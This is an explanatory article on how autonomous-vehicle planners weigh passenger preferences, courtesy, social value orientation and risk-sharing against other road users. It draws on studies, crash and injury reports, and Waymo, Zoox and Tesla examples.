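Weather changed some of the ratings. With the sportive style, participants felt less relaxed in rain (5.1 out of 10) than in clear weather (6.1), and they gave the car lower marks for how well it assessed the situation. A car that drove the same way in all weather would therefore feel worse in rain.

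People's descriptions of their own driving are a weak guide to how they drive. In *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024) had 62 German drivers (45 men and 17 women) fill in a questionnaire that scores people as careful, angry, reckless or anxious drivers, and then drive an instrumented car. The scores correlated modestly with the measurements, mainly acceleration and jerk, while the details of how people took bends varied greatly between drivers. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would mean that the questionnaire accounts for 9% of the variation between drivers. A company that used such a questionnaire to set up each customer's car would set up many of the cars wrongly.

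Most of the evidence on what people prefer comes from simulators and test tracks. Haselberger and colleagues compared their simulator experiment with 20 earlier studies, only two of which took place in ordinary highway traffic. A few short rides cannot show what people want after a year of commuting, when the car no longer surprises them and they might care more about arriving on time.

### Choosing a profile

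If people differ, the simplest remedy is to let them choose. The two German studies describe current driving functions as having fixed settings that suit an average driver. A German government commission on the ethics of automated driving criticised how this makes users adapt to the machine.

Tesla lets the driver choose a speed profile in Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. In October 2025 the profiles ranged from "Sloth" through "Chill", "Standard" and "Hurry" to "Mad Max". Tesla's release notes from that month describe Sloth as slower than Chill, with more conservative lane choices, and Mad Max as faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes. The personalities in openpilot work similarly.

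A profile sets many weights at once. Someone who wants to arrive early but hates hard braking finds no suitable profile, because the fast ones are also harsh. Separate settings for speed and smoothness, with three levels each, would give nine combinations instead of three, and a third setting for following distance would give 27. More settings help only people who know what they want, and Haselberger, Schick and Müller cite research showing that most drivers do not know which settings they prefer. Basu's participants would probably have had trouble even with a short list. Drivers who wrongly think of themselves as defensive might choose the defensive profile for that reason and still like it. Engineers who then "corrected" the setting to match their real driving would make the ride worse.

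Passengers in driverless taxis have less say. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* lists the controls they can use when something goes wrong. Waymo's app and screen have a command to pull over, Tesla's Cybercab has the same command and a stop button, and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has a button that calls its support staff. Passengers can use these controls to end the ride or get help, but not to make the car take the next bend more gently. A company that counts only how often people press them would learn about frightening rides but miss those that were just unpleasant.

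### Planners that learn one passenger's taste

The other remedy is for the car to work out the settings itself. *Drive My Way* (Yang et al., 2026) uses preference optimisation to fit a planner to one person's driving habits and plain-language requests. The planner is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and words and outputs driving actions.

Habits and requests give different information. Habits show what a person usually does, and a request shows what that person wants on this trip. The harsh, medium and gentle stops from the earlier braking example illustrate why a planner might need both. As before, a is the weight on lost seconds and b the weight on squared braking. Suppose "I'm late" triples a, and "I feel sick" doubles b:

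| Passenger's usual weights | Usual stop | After "I'm late" | After "I feel sick" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | Medium | Harsh | Gentle |
| a = 1, b = 1.5 | Gentle | Medium | Gentle |

The same request produces a harsh stop for the first passenger and a medium one for the second. A planner given only the request would have to stop the same way for both. This example is simplified because a vision-language-action model has no visible weights for a request to change.

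The preference studies raise a doubt about the part of the method that learns from people's driving habits. If people like a gentler ride than they give themselves, the car will start with a style that is too aggressive for them. Haselberger and colleagues describe an earlier system, from 2023, that may be easier to correct. It learns a compact numerical description of a person's style and can then adjust the aggressiveness while keeping the rest of that style. Engineers could have it learn how someone takes bends and overtakes, then turn the aggressiveness down by default.

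Asking people to compare rides avoids the problem, because they choose what they like as passengers. But Yang and colleagues warn that the improvement may be limited if the two trajectories in a pair do not expose a real trade-off, such as one between comfort and safety.

### Settings that affect people outside

Gentle acceleration away from a traffic light matters mostly to the people in the car. Other settings change the risk to people who never chose them. The sportive style in the German simulator shows how. The researchers calculated how far the car should move from the centre of its lane in a bend:

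offset = k × sideways acceleration + constant

In a left-hand bend of 100 m radius at 60 km/h, the sideways acceleration is 2.8 m/s². The car's offset from the lane centre, in metres, is k times this acceleration plus a constant. The passive style (k = 0.042, constant −0.09) puts the car 3 cm left of the centre. The sportive style (k = 0.141, constant 0.135) puts it 53 cm to the left, towards the oncoming lane. The car stops cutting the bend when it detects oncoming traffic within its preview distance of 80 m. Two vehicles approaching each other, each at 60 km/h, cover that distance in 2.4 seconds. An oncoming motorcyclist therefore bears part of the risk of the passenger's sportier ride, because the car may detect the motorcycle late.

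Tesla's rolling stop was also a choice offered to the driver, and its cost would have fallen on whoever was crossing the road. One answer is to let passengers choose only within limits that protect others:

minimise the passenger's cost, subject to the risk to others staying below a fixed limit

The passenger's settings affect the cost function but not the safety limit. As with the ranked rules described earlier, everyone else's safety comes before the passenger's preferences.

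The weakness of this arrangement is that a cost function that rewards speed will push the car to the limit whenever leaving more room would slow it down. Suppose the limit is 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, and the standard profile usually leaves 2 metres. A fast profile that puts a high weight on saving time would routinely pass at 1.5 metres. If a regulator had chosen 1.5 metres as the least acceptable distance on a narrow street, it would become the normal distance for everyone in a hurry. Designers could prevent this by keeping both the limit and a penalty for closeness that the passenger cannot change.

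Slow profiles also delay the traffic behind, but a delay of a few seconds is a much smaller imposition than passing a cyclist more closely. It therefore seems reasonable to give passengers more freedom to choose cautious driving than aggressive driving. If anything, companies face commercial pressure to do the opposite, because passengers, not cyclists, pay for the ride and can rate it.

### When the car brakes too hard

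Caution can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. In 2026 the news site TechCrunch used records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, to report on injuries to the test drivers who sit in autonomous vehicles during development. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* puts the number of reported injuries at Waymo and Zoox at more than 20. Engadget's summary of the same report says there were dozens in one year, which the other accounts do not support.

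According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (2026), Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Zoox's drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for debris that did not exist. Injuries at both companies included whiplash, sprains and, according to Gizmodo, back pain.

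Not all of this braking necessarily comes from a poor objective. If the car detects debris where there is none, the fault begins in perception. Zoox's cars also stopped suddenly in what the company calls "nogo" events, when an internal problem shuts down the whole autonomous system. But the objective determines how the car responds to an uncertain detection. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for hitting real debris and 1 for a hard stop, because the designers counted only the discomfort of stopping. The car then brakes hard whenever the chance that the debris is real exceeds 0.1%. If the designers raise the penalty for a hard stop to 20 to account for whiplash, the threshold rises to 2%.

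Neither threshold is safe on its own. Among 100 doubtful objects that each have a 1% chance of being real, the first car makes about 99 needless hard stops, and the second brakes for none and hits about one. A better objective lets the car slow gently while the object is still far away, which barely disturbs the passengers and gives the sensors time to collect more data. This works only if the car detects the object early and its designers have included gentle slowing as an option.

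The injury records cannot show how common the problem is. Only workplaces with 100 or more employees in designated high-hazard industries must submit details of each injury, according to OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Case Detail Data Dictionary* (2024). The records include employees' total hours but not the miles they drove. Waymo pointed to tens of millions of miles with human operators, and Zoox called its injuries minimal compared with millions of miles of testing. If Transdev's 11 injuries happened over 10 million miles, the rate would be about one every 900,000 miles. Over 40 million miles, it would be about one every 3.6 million.

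The records cover only employees, so they contain no injuries to paying passengers. Passengers may be at lower risk, because test drivers spend whole shifts in the cars and try out software that is not ready for the public. But test drivers watch the road and expect trouble, while a passenger may be bending down to pick up a bag.

Crash statistics leave out passengers who are injured when a car brakes hard without hitting anything. Engadget reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars were in about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. A car that brakes this way may even improve that figure if its extra caution prevents a few crashes. A company that judged its software by crashes alone would have no reason to make the braking gentler.

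Unnecessary braking can also injure people outside the vehicle. A chronology that Zoox filed with NHTSA describes two crashes of test vehicles in April 2024. In Las Vegas, a Zoox vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle accelerating to overtake the car hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, the software wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle coming up quickly from behind. The car braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into it. Claims Journal (2025) reports that both motorcyclists were injured, and that Zoox wrote in its filing that the software may have "reacted overcautiously" to cyclists near a crossing.

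Zoox changed the software and told the regulator that it did not consider either problem a defect, because the situations were rare and the severity was low. It had reported no repeat of either problem since the second crash, but it still recalled 258 of its driving systems in March 2025.

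## Dealing with other road users

People react to what an autonomous vehicle does, as the motorcyclists behind the two Zoox cars had to when the cars braked. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of California incidents, which found that human drivers rear-ended the autonomous vehicle in 57% of crashes. Many of those crashes happened because the vehicle did something the driver didn't expect.

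Many planners treat other road users as moving obstacles that don't react to the car. They predict where everyone will be over the next few seconds, assume the car's own movements won't change that, and search for a trajectory that stays clear of everyone. In dense traffic, there may be no such trajectory. Suppose the car needs a 20-metre gap to join a motorway, and the drivers already there leave 15 metres. If the planner predicts that they will all hold their speed, it never finds a gap. A human driver would signal and edge over, and somebody would usually drop back to make room.

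### Planning with the other driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that takes the other driver's response into account. In principle this is a two-player game, with each driver reasoning about the other. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives two reasons for not solving the full game: it takes far too much computing, and people do not solve games while driving. In the simplified version, the car commits to a plan and the driver makes the best of it:

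driver's response to plan p = the actions that maximise the driver's reward, given p

car's plan = the p that maximises the car's reward, given the driver's response to p

The planner takes a candidate plan, computes the driver's best response to it, scores the plan and response together using the car's own reward, and adjusts the plan to raise the score. The car then carries out the first step and replans, as in ordinary model predictive control. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of five features, including speed, distance from the lane centre and closeness to other cars. Sadigh used inverse reinforcement learning to fit the weights to one person's driving in a simulator.

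Suppose a car can change lanes either behind a human driver or ahead of them, with these costs:

| Car's plan | Driver's response | Cost to the car | Cost to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge behind | Holds speed | 4 | 0 |
| Merge ahead | Holds speed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Merge ahead | Brakes | 1 | 5 |

A planner that treats the driver as an obstacle predicts that the driver will hold speed. Merging ahead would then cause a crash (a penalty of 1,000), so the planner merges behind (a penalty of 4). A planner that models the driver's response predicts that the driver will brake, at a penalty of 5 to the driver, rather than crash. It therefore merges ahead, at a penalty of 1. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows the same contrast in their simulator.

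The planner also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. A user study in which people drove the other car suggested that the planner could change their driving as intended.

It can also act in order to find out what a driver is like. The poster gives a reward for this:

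reward = uncertainty about the driver before − uncertainty after + λ × progress towards the goal

An autonomous car can test how attentive or aggressive another driver is, for example by inching forward at a junction and seeing whether that driver slows down. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that this kind of probing estimates driving style and attention much better than watching passively.

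The method depends on the driver responding as the model predicts. If the driver in the table fails to brake with probability q, the expected cost of merging ahead is 1 + 999q, which exceeds 4 once q is above 0.3%. A driver who looks at a phone for one second in every hundred is over that limit. Sadigh acknowledges that the model would not work well with adversarial drivers.

### When influence becomes bullying

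In the table, merging ahead lowers the car's cost by 3 and raises the driver's by 5, but the car's objective doesn't include the driver's cost. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, call such an objective selfish. Older planners had equally selfish objectives, but they treated people as obstacles, so the cars kept out of the way. Once planners could predict how people would react to the car, cars began to cut people off and inch forward at junctions so they could go first. Sun and colleagues argue that omissions from the cost function matter more as planners improve.

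The defence is that all drivers influence each other. Sadigh's later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car that nudges into a lane so that the drivers there slow down. She describes this driving as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. This is a good defence of an ordinary merge, which the other driver can see coming and refuse.

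*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulated car that blocks a human driver on purpose. The car first tests how fast the driver wants to go. If that speed is above a cutoff, for instance 23 m/s (83 km/h), the car slows down in front of the driver when there is a wide gap in the next lane, and the driver changes lanes. The aim is to help fast drivers move over safely, but the driver sees only a car braking for no apparent reason. On a real road, some drivers would tailgate or brake too late.

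The problem remains even when the aim is public-spirited. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes training autonomous vehicles to form alliances and influence human drivers for the benefit of the whole group. The drivers have not agreed to this, and somebody has to define the group's benefit for them.

One way to tell communication from manipulation is to ask whether the manoeuvre would still work if the other driver knew its purpose. A turn signal works because people understand it, but slowing down to make someone change lanes may work only while they take it for ordinary slow traffic.

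### Courtesy as a term in the cost

Sun and colleagues add the other driver's inconvenience to the car's cost:

total cost = car's own cost + λ × inconvenience

inconvenience = max(0, driver's cost under the car's plan − driver's cost in a baseline case)

The weight λ sets how much courtesy counts. In the lane-change example, the other driver has a cost of 0 if undisturbed, so merging ahead causes an inconvenience of 5. The total cost is 1 + 5λ for merging ahead and 4 for merging behind, so the car merges behind if λ is above 0.6.

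In simulation, raising λ, the weight on the courtesy term, made the car leave a larger gap when it merged ahead of a driver, so the driver braked less. When the driver was going slightly faster, the car merged behind. At a junction, a car without the courtesy term turned left at once and forced an oncoming driver to brake, while one with it waited.

The formula subtracts a baseline because a driver stuck in a jam has a high cost whatever the car does, and penalising the car for all of it would make the car too cautious. The car also gets no credit for leaving the driver better off than in the baseline. Sun and colleagues base this on research showing that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

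The choice of baseline matters as much as the weight. Sun and colleagues tried three baselines in a scene where a human driver is about to turn right and the autonomous car is coming from the left. The manoeuvres in the table below come from their simulation, and the costs assume a value of 3 for the driver having to wait.

| Baseline | Driver's cost in the baseline | Inconvenience if the car goes first | What the car did |
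|---|---|---|---|
| The car is not there | 0 | 3 | Gave way |
| The car does all it can to help the driver | 0 | 3 | Gave way |
| The car carries on as before | 3 | 0 | Went first |

The baseline therefore sets what the driver is entitled to expect, much as a right-of-way rule does. The last baseline also has a loophole, because a car that is already speeding can keep speeding without causing any "inconvenience".

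With the most generous baselines, courtesy to one person can inconvenience another. In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the car's lane while a human driver approached from the other direction. The car backed up to block a third vehicle behind it so that the human could pass undisturbed. The car's objective gave no weight to the vehicle behind. Sun and colleagues say this behavior may not be practical on real roads and acknowledge that it is hard to be courteous to everyone at once.

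They also tested whether courtesy helps explain human driving. They fitted one cost function with the courtesy term and one without it to 100 of 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California. On the other 53, the trajectories planned with the courtesy term were closer to what the drivers did. Some of this apparent courtesy could be caution, because a large gap also protects the merging driver, although both cost functions already included a safety term.

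With the weight on reaching the target lane fixed at 1, adding a courtesy term lowered the weight on keeping to the speed limit from about 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on jerk from 580 to 67,000. Engineers who left courtesy out would have greatly overestimated how much these drivers cared about keeping to the speed limit and underestimated how much they cared about smoothness.

Sun and colleagues do not think designers should simply copy the human level of courtesy. They suggest that λ could be higher than in human driving, particularly when the car has no passengers to delay, but they offer no method for choosing its value.

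### Social value orientation

Schwarting and colleagues use a measure from social psychology, social value orientation, which expresses how much a person values someone else's outcome compared with their own. It is an angle, φ:

utility = cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × the other's outcome

A driver with a social value orientation of 0° is egoistic and counts only their own outcome. At 45°, a prosocial driver counts both outcomes equally, and at 90° a driver counts only the other person's. At −45°, a competitive driver counts the other person's loss as a gain.

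Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap together. Yielding would delay the autonomous car by 3 seconds, and going first would delay the other driver by 5. If the autonomous car weights its own delay by cos φ and the other driver's by sin φ, the utility of yielding is −3 cos φ and the utility of going first is −5 sin φ.

| φ | Utility of yielding | Utility of going | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
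| −45° | −2.12 | +3.54 | Goes |
| 0° | −3.00 | 0.00 | Goes |
| 20° | −2.82 | −1.71 | Goes |
| 31° | −2.57 | −2.58 | Almost a tie |
| 45° | −2.12 | −3.54 | Yields |

The car goes when 5 sin φ is less than 3 cos φ, so tan φ must be below 0.6 and φ below about 31°. If the other car has two more behind it, and each would also lose 5 seconds, the total loss to others is 15 seconds and the limit falls to about 11°. A car with φ at 20° would then yield, but only if its designers had included the cars behind in the formula.

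Schwarting and colleagues use the angle mainly to predict other drivers. Their software computes how a driver would move at each of a range of angles, then picks the angle that best matches the driver's actual movement. It computes all the drivers' plans together as a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan. In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, the autonomous car waited for two egoistic drivers to pass and turned when an altruistic one slowed down.

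They tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The table shows the mean squared error in predicted position, scaled so that the simplest method's error is 1.

| Prediction method | Error |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Drivers react to each other, all egoistic | 0.947 |
| Drivers react, each with the fixed angle that fits best | 0.821 |
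| Drivers react, with angles updated during the merge | 0.753 |

Allowing for reactions alone cut the squared error by 5%. Most of the 25% reduction came from letting drivers differ in how selfish they are. The typical distance between the predicted and actual positions fell by only about 13%, because the error is squared.

The angle does not necessarily describe a driver's character. In one merge, a driver looked egoistic at first, then prosocial while dropping back to let another car in, then egoistic again when closing the gap a few seconds later. Merging drivers also looked more competitive than drivers already in the lane, but someone who has to get into a congested lane may have little choice. This hardly matters for prediction, since the planner only has to predict what the driver will do next, but it would matter if a car treated someone less considerately because it had classified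 them as selfish.

The prediction test also cannot show which angle the autonomous car itself should have. Schwarting and colleagues say the user could set it, or it could change with the situation, becoming more competitive during merges. They also suggest a prosocial angle may be desirable. Rong, Wu and colleagues (2025) build on the idea in *Smart prediction-planning algorithm for connected and autonomous vehicle*.

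A passenger who sets the angle has an incentive to go first, because the passenger saves 3 seconds and other people lose the 5. A taxi company has a similar incentive to put its paying passengers first. If its fleet had a million such encounters a day and always went first, its passengers would save about 830 hours and other people would lose about 1,390. A regulator could require an angle of at least 45°, so that other people's seconds count at least as much as the passenger's. But the regulator would also have to define how outcomes are scored, since a company that counted a passenger's second as worth two of anyone else's could meet the rule and still go first.

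### The pedestrian game

A car with a social value orientation angle of 90° gives way to everybody, so people may learn to take advantage of it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this with game theory. It compares a pedestrian and a car at a crossing to two drivers playing chicken, who speed towards each other until one swerves and loses.

The Planetizen article *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* explains why pedestrians usually give way today, even where they have the right of way. They have far more to lose in a collision than the driver, who might be drunk or not looking. An autonomous vehicle that reliably stops removes the fear of being hit.

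Suppose a pedestrian would save 10 seconds by stepping out, and considers being hit as bad as losing 100 million seconds, or about three years. Stepping out is worthwhile if the chance of being hit is below one in 10 million. The pedestrian therefore waits if one human driver in 10,000 fails to stop, but steps out if only one autonomous vehicle in 100 million does. Stepping out is safe enough only if the car has room to brake, which takes about 18 metres at 40 km/h with a response time of half a second and braking of 5 m/s².

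According to a summary by UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, he concluded that autonomous vehicles could help make neighbourhoods more pedestrian-friendly, but that slow progress through city traffic could put people off using them. A company could restore pedestrians' fear by making its cars stop less reliably, but that would mean deliberately putting people at risk.

The model also assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are autonomous. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that pedestrians may be unable to tell while the technology is spreading, and so may wait to see whether a car stops.

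San Francisco comes close to meeting the model's conditions. In the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reports that residents easily recognise Waymo's cars, and that for years the cars waited for others at stop signs and let other drivers in. This supports the more general idea that a car that always gives way loses out in traffic.

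There is less evidence that pedestrians exploit the cars' caution. One of Bindley's interviewees was stuck in a Waymo for several minutes because someone was unloading furniture from a double-parked car. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), a reader describes Waymos that freeze or overreact at minor obstacles and cause traffic jams. Both kinds of delay can happen without anyone exploiting the car's caution. A proper test would compare how often people step out in front of autonomous and human-driven cars on the same streets.

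### Waymo's "confidently assertive" driving

In 2025 Waymo's cars became noticeably bolder. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

If a car's courtesy term covers only the driver it yields to, it misses the delay to everyone else. Suppose the car gives up its turn at a four-way stop, which saves another driver 5 seconds. Its own passenger and each of the four cars waiting behind lose 3 seconds, for a total of 15 seconds, three times what the other driver saved.

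But residents and police reported more than cars taking their turn:

- A driver saw two Waymos change lanes at the same time in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so.
- At a multilane four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling.
- Marc Schreiber was on a crossing in front of a Waymo, which began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it.
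- A resident had heard from a friend that a Waymo rolled through a stop sign. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop completely.
- In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign and pulled it over. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker. California police could not then issue a citation to a car without a driver, although the law was about to change.

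Opinions depended partly on whether people were riding in the cars or walking near them. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes as a passenger, now found Waymos at least as capable downtown as an Uber driver, although some of the gaps they left alarmed her. Schreiber, who was on foot, preferred the old behaviour. A handful of people in a newspaper article cannot show what most residents think, but this difference is to be expected if the new behaviour saves passengers time and other people have to react to it.

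Ludwick defended the cars by saying that they are designed to respect the rules of the road, but that rules can conflict. A driver must not cross a double yellow line but must not obstruct traffic either, so a human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would cross the line to go round it. Waymo now lets its cars do the same. Gerdes and Thornton simulated this blocked-lane problem.

That argument does not cover the U-turn or the lane change without a signal. No conflicting rule required either of them, and signalling would not have inconvenienced the passenger. Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents. In WRVO's interview with Bindley, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the host attributed the illegal U-turns and risky manoeuvres to the change in programming. That may be right, but a missed sign or a faulty map could also have caused the U-turn,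 as with the alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis.

### What crash figures leave out

Waymo also claims that, over 100 million driverless miles in five cities, its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers did, Bindley reports. Supporters of robotaxis in San Francisco also cite much lower pedestrian injury rates, according to Axios.

The 91% comes from Waymo, and Bindley's article does not explain how the company calculated the human rate. A fair baseline would cover the same kinds of road in the same cities and count crashes the same way. Suppose human drivers would have had 22 serious crashes over those miles and Waymo had 2, a 91% reduction. If the true human figure were only 11, or if Waymo had had 4 crashes, the reduction would still be 82%. So even if the baseline were double the true human rate, Waymo's cars would have had far fewer serious crashes.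 The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figure of about 65% fewer crashes in 2025 also supports this conclusion.

These figures are much weaker evidence about assertive driving. If the 91% covers all 100 million miles, it includes the years when the cars were very cautious. To find out whether driving more assertively made the streets safer or more dangerous, Waymo would have to compare crash rates on similar streets before and after the change.

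Crash figures also leave out harm that involves no crash. A car that blocks a lane and delays 100 vehicles by a minute each causes 100 minutes of delay without changing the crash rate. An ambulance that arrives late because a stationary car was in its way wouldn't appear in the figures either.

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. It had documented several cases in which driverless vehicles drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It noted that human drivers who obstruct responders face fines and even jail.

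Some of these failures begin in perception, for example if the software does not recognise a flare. Others could come from the objective. When the software cannot interpret a situation, stopping is usually safest for the passengers, and an objective that counts only collisions and comfort does not reward moving out of a fire engine's way. Sun and colleagues' courtesy term would not necessarily help. If the baseline is that the car carries on as before, the term counts no inconvenience when a car that has already stopped in front of the fire engine stays there.

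Social value orientation has a different weakness. A controller using it can count the seconds that the firefighters lose, but delaying a fire engine by a second matters far more than delaying a commuter by a second. Designers need to either give emergency vehicles a much larger weight or add a separate rule that takes priority over ordinary courtesy. Such a rule also needs limits. Waymo issued its school-bus recall after cars passed stopped buses to avoid holding up priority vehicles.

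NHTSA told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately, and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. The letter doesn't name any company or give the number of incidents or miles driven, so readers can't use it to calculate a rate or compare driverless vehicles with human drivers. Developers could make that possible by reporting each time a vehicle obstructs a responder and how long the delay lasts, along with their crashes.

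## Sharing risk between people

A car's position and speed affect how likely people are to get hurt. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a car driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the risk to the cyclist, while moving left increases the risk to the car's passenger, because the lorry is much heavier. On a two-way road, moving left also puts oncoming drivers at some risk. Slowing down would make a collision with the cyclist less harmful, but drivers behind may have to brake.

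Nobody in this scene is about to crash, so Gerdes and Thornton's proposed ranking of collisions does not determine where the car should drive. A controller designed to minimise only the passenger's risk would keep the car well away from the lorry and pass close to the cyclist. Companies have a commercial reason to favour the passenger, as with fast driving profiles.

### Estimating each person's risk

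Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that estimates these risks and weighs them openly. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023. The planner repeats four steps:

1. Generate many candidate trajectories and estimate the risk that each one puts on each road user.
2. Sort the trajectories by validity. The best group is physically possible, free of expected collisions and below a maximum acceptable risk.
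3. Calculate a cost for each trajectory in the best group that is not empty.
4. Follow the trajectory with the lowest cost for one time step, then start again.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

R = p × H

A neural network predicts where each road user will be and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The planner then uses this to calculate p, the chance that the road user and the car will overlap.

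H runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability that the collision would cause a serious or worse injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the person's speed changes:

Δv for A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

A and B are the two road users, m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. The constant c_area accounts for which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted c₀, c₁ and c_area to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

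Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is riding at 15 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The collision changes the cyclist's speed by 33 km/h and the car's by only 2 km/h. If the car is travelling at 30 km/h instead, the cyclist's speed changes by 14 km/h. H is therefore very different for the cyclist and the car's passenger, and the car's speed affects the cyclist's H far more than the passenger's.

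The planner calculates p × H for each moment of a trajectory and uses the highest value as that person's risk.

### Total risk, equality and the worst-off

The planner combines the risks into one cost:

risk cost = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M

- J_B is the average risk over all road users, including the car's occupants. Minimising it minimises the total.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
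- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ that brings it into a similar range to the other terms.

The full cost function also includes comfort and progress. Suppose trajectory A passes close to the cyclist and trajectory B moves towards the lorry. The risks below are far higher than in normal driving, to keep the numbers readable.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B | Lower value |
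|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | B |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | A |
| Total risk | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | A |
| Difference between the two | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | B |
| Largest individual risk | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | B |

A planner that minimises total risk picks A, while one that minimises the largest individual risk picks B. A planner that uses only J_B and J_E picks B once w_E is more than a tenth of w_B.

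J_M applies the philosopher John Rawls's idea of protecting the worst-off person, but it is based on harm alone, not probability, so it does not minimise the largest individual risk. If the car drives at the same speed on both trajectories, hitting the cyclist would do about as much harm on A as on B, and the same is true of hitting the lorry. J_M therefore barely distinguishes A from B, although the car is more likely to hit the cyclist on A. It would favour a third trajectory on which the car slows down.

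Geisslinger gives a case against using each term alone:

| Rule used alone | Option it picks | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total risk | One person has a 50% chance of a harm of 1.0, the other has no risk | Both have a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6 |
| Smallest difference in risk | Both suffer a harm of 1.0 for certain | One has a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1, the other has no risk |
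| Smallest possible harm | The two suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 for certain | Both have a 50% chance of a harm of 1.0 |

These cases are a reason to combine the terms, but a weighted sum can still have their faults. If w_E is more than half of w_B, the sum, which the planner minimizes, falls when the safest person's risk rises, even if nobody else benefits. With equal weights, the first two terms add up to 0.00145 for trajectory A. If the passenger's risk rose from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and the cyclist's stayed the same, the two terms would add up to only 0.00125. A planner with these weights would choose the second situation, although it is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist.

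The maximum acceptable risk works as a constraint. A limit of 0.0009 per person rules out trajectory A, so the car takes B regardless of the totals. A limit of 0.0003 rules out both, and the car stays behind the cyclist if that keeps everyone's risk within the limit. If no trajectory meets the limit, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises only the risk cost. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value of the limit to public debate.

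The planner also accounts for responsibility. In J_B, it multiplies a person's risk by 1 − r, where r is above zero if that person is responsible for the danger, for example by running a red light. The value of r stays below 1 so that the planner never ignores anyone's risk completely. But the car cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker. Geisslinger also acknowledges that people could see giving less weight to someone's risk as a punishment.

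### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They weighted the three terms equally and compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the risk to the car, and a "standard" one, which ignored risk.

In a comparison of the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner put about as much risk on the car as the selfish planner did, but much less on other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

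The simulated crashes support this less clearly, because total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. If so, the test shows that the ethical planner reduces its own estimates of risk, but gives weaker evidence that it reduces injuries.

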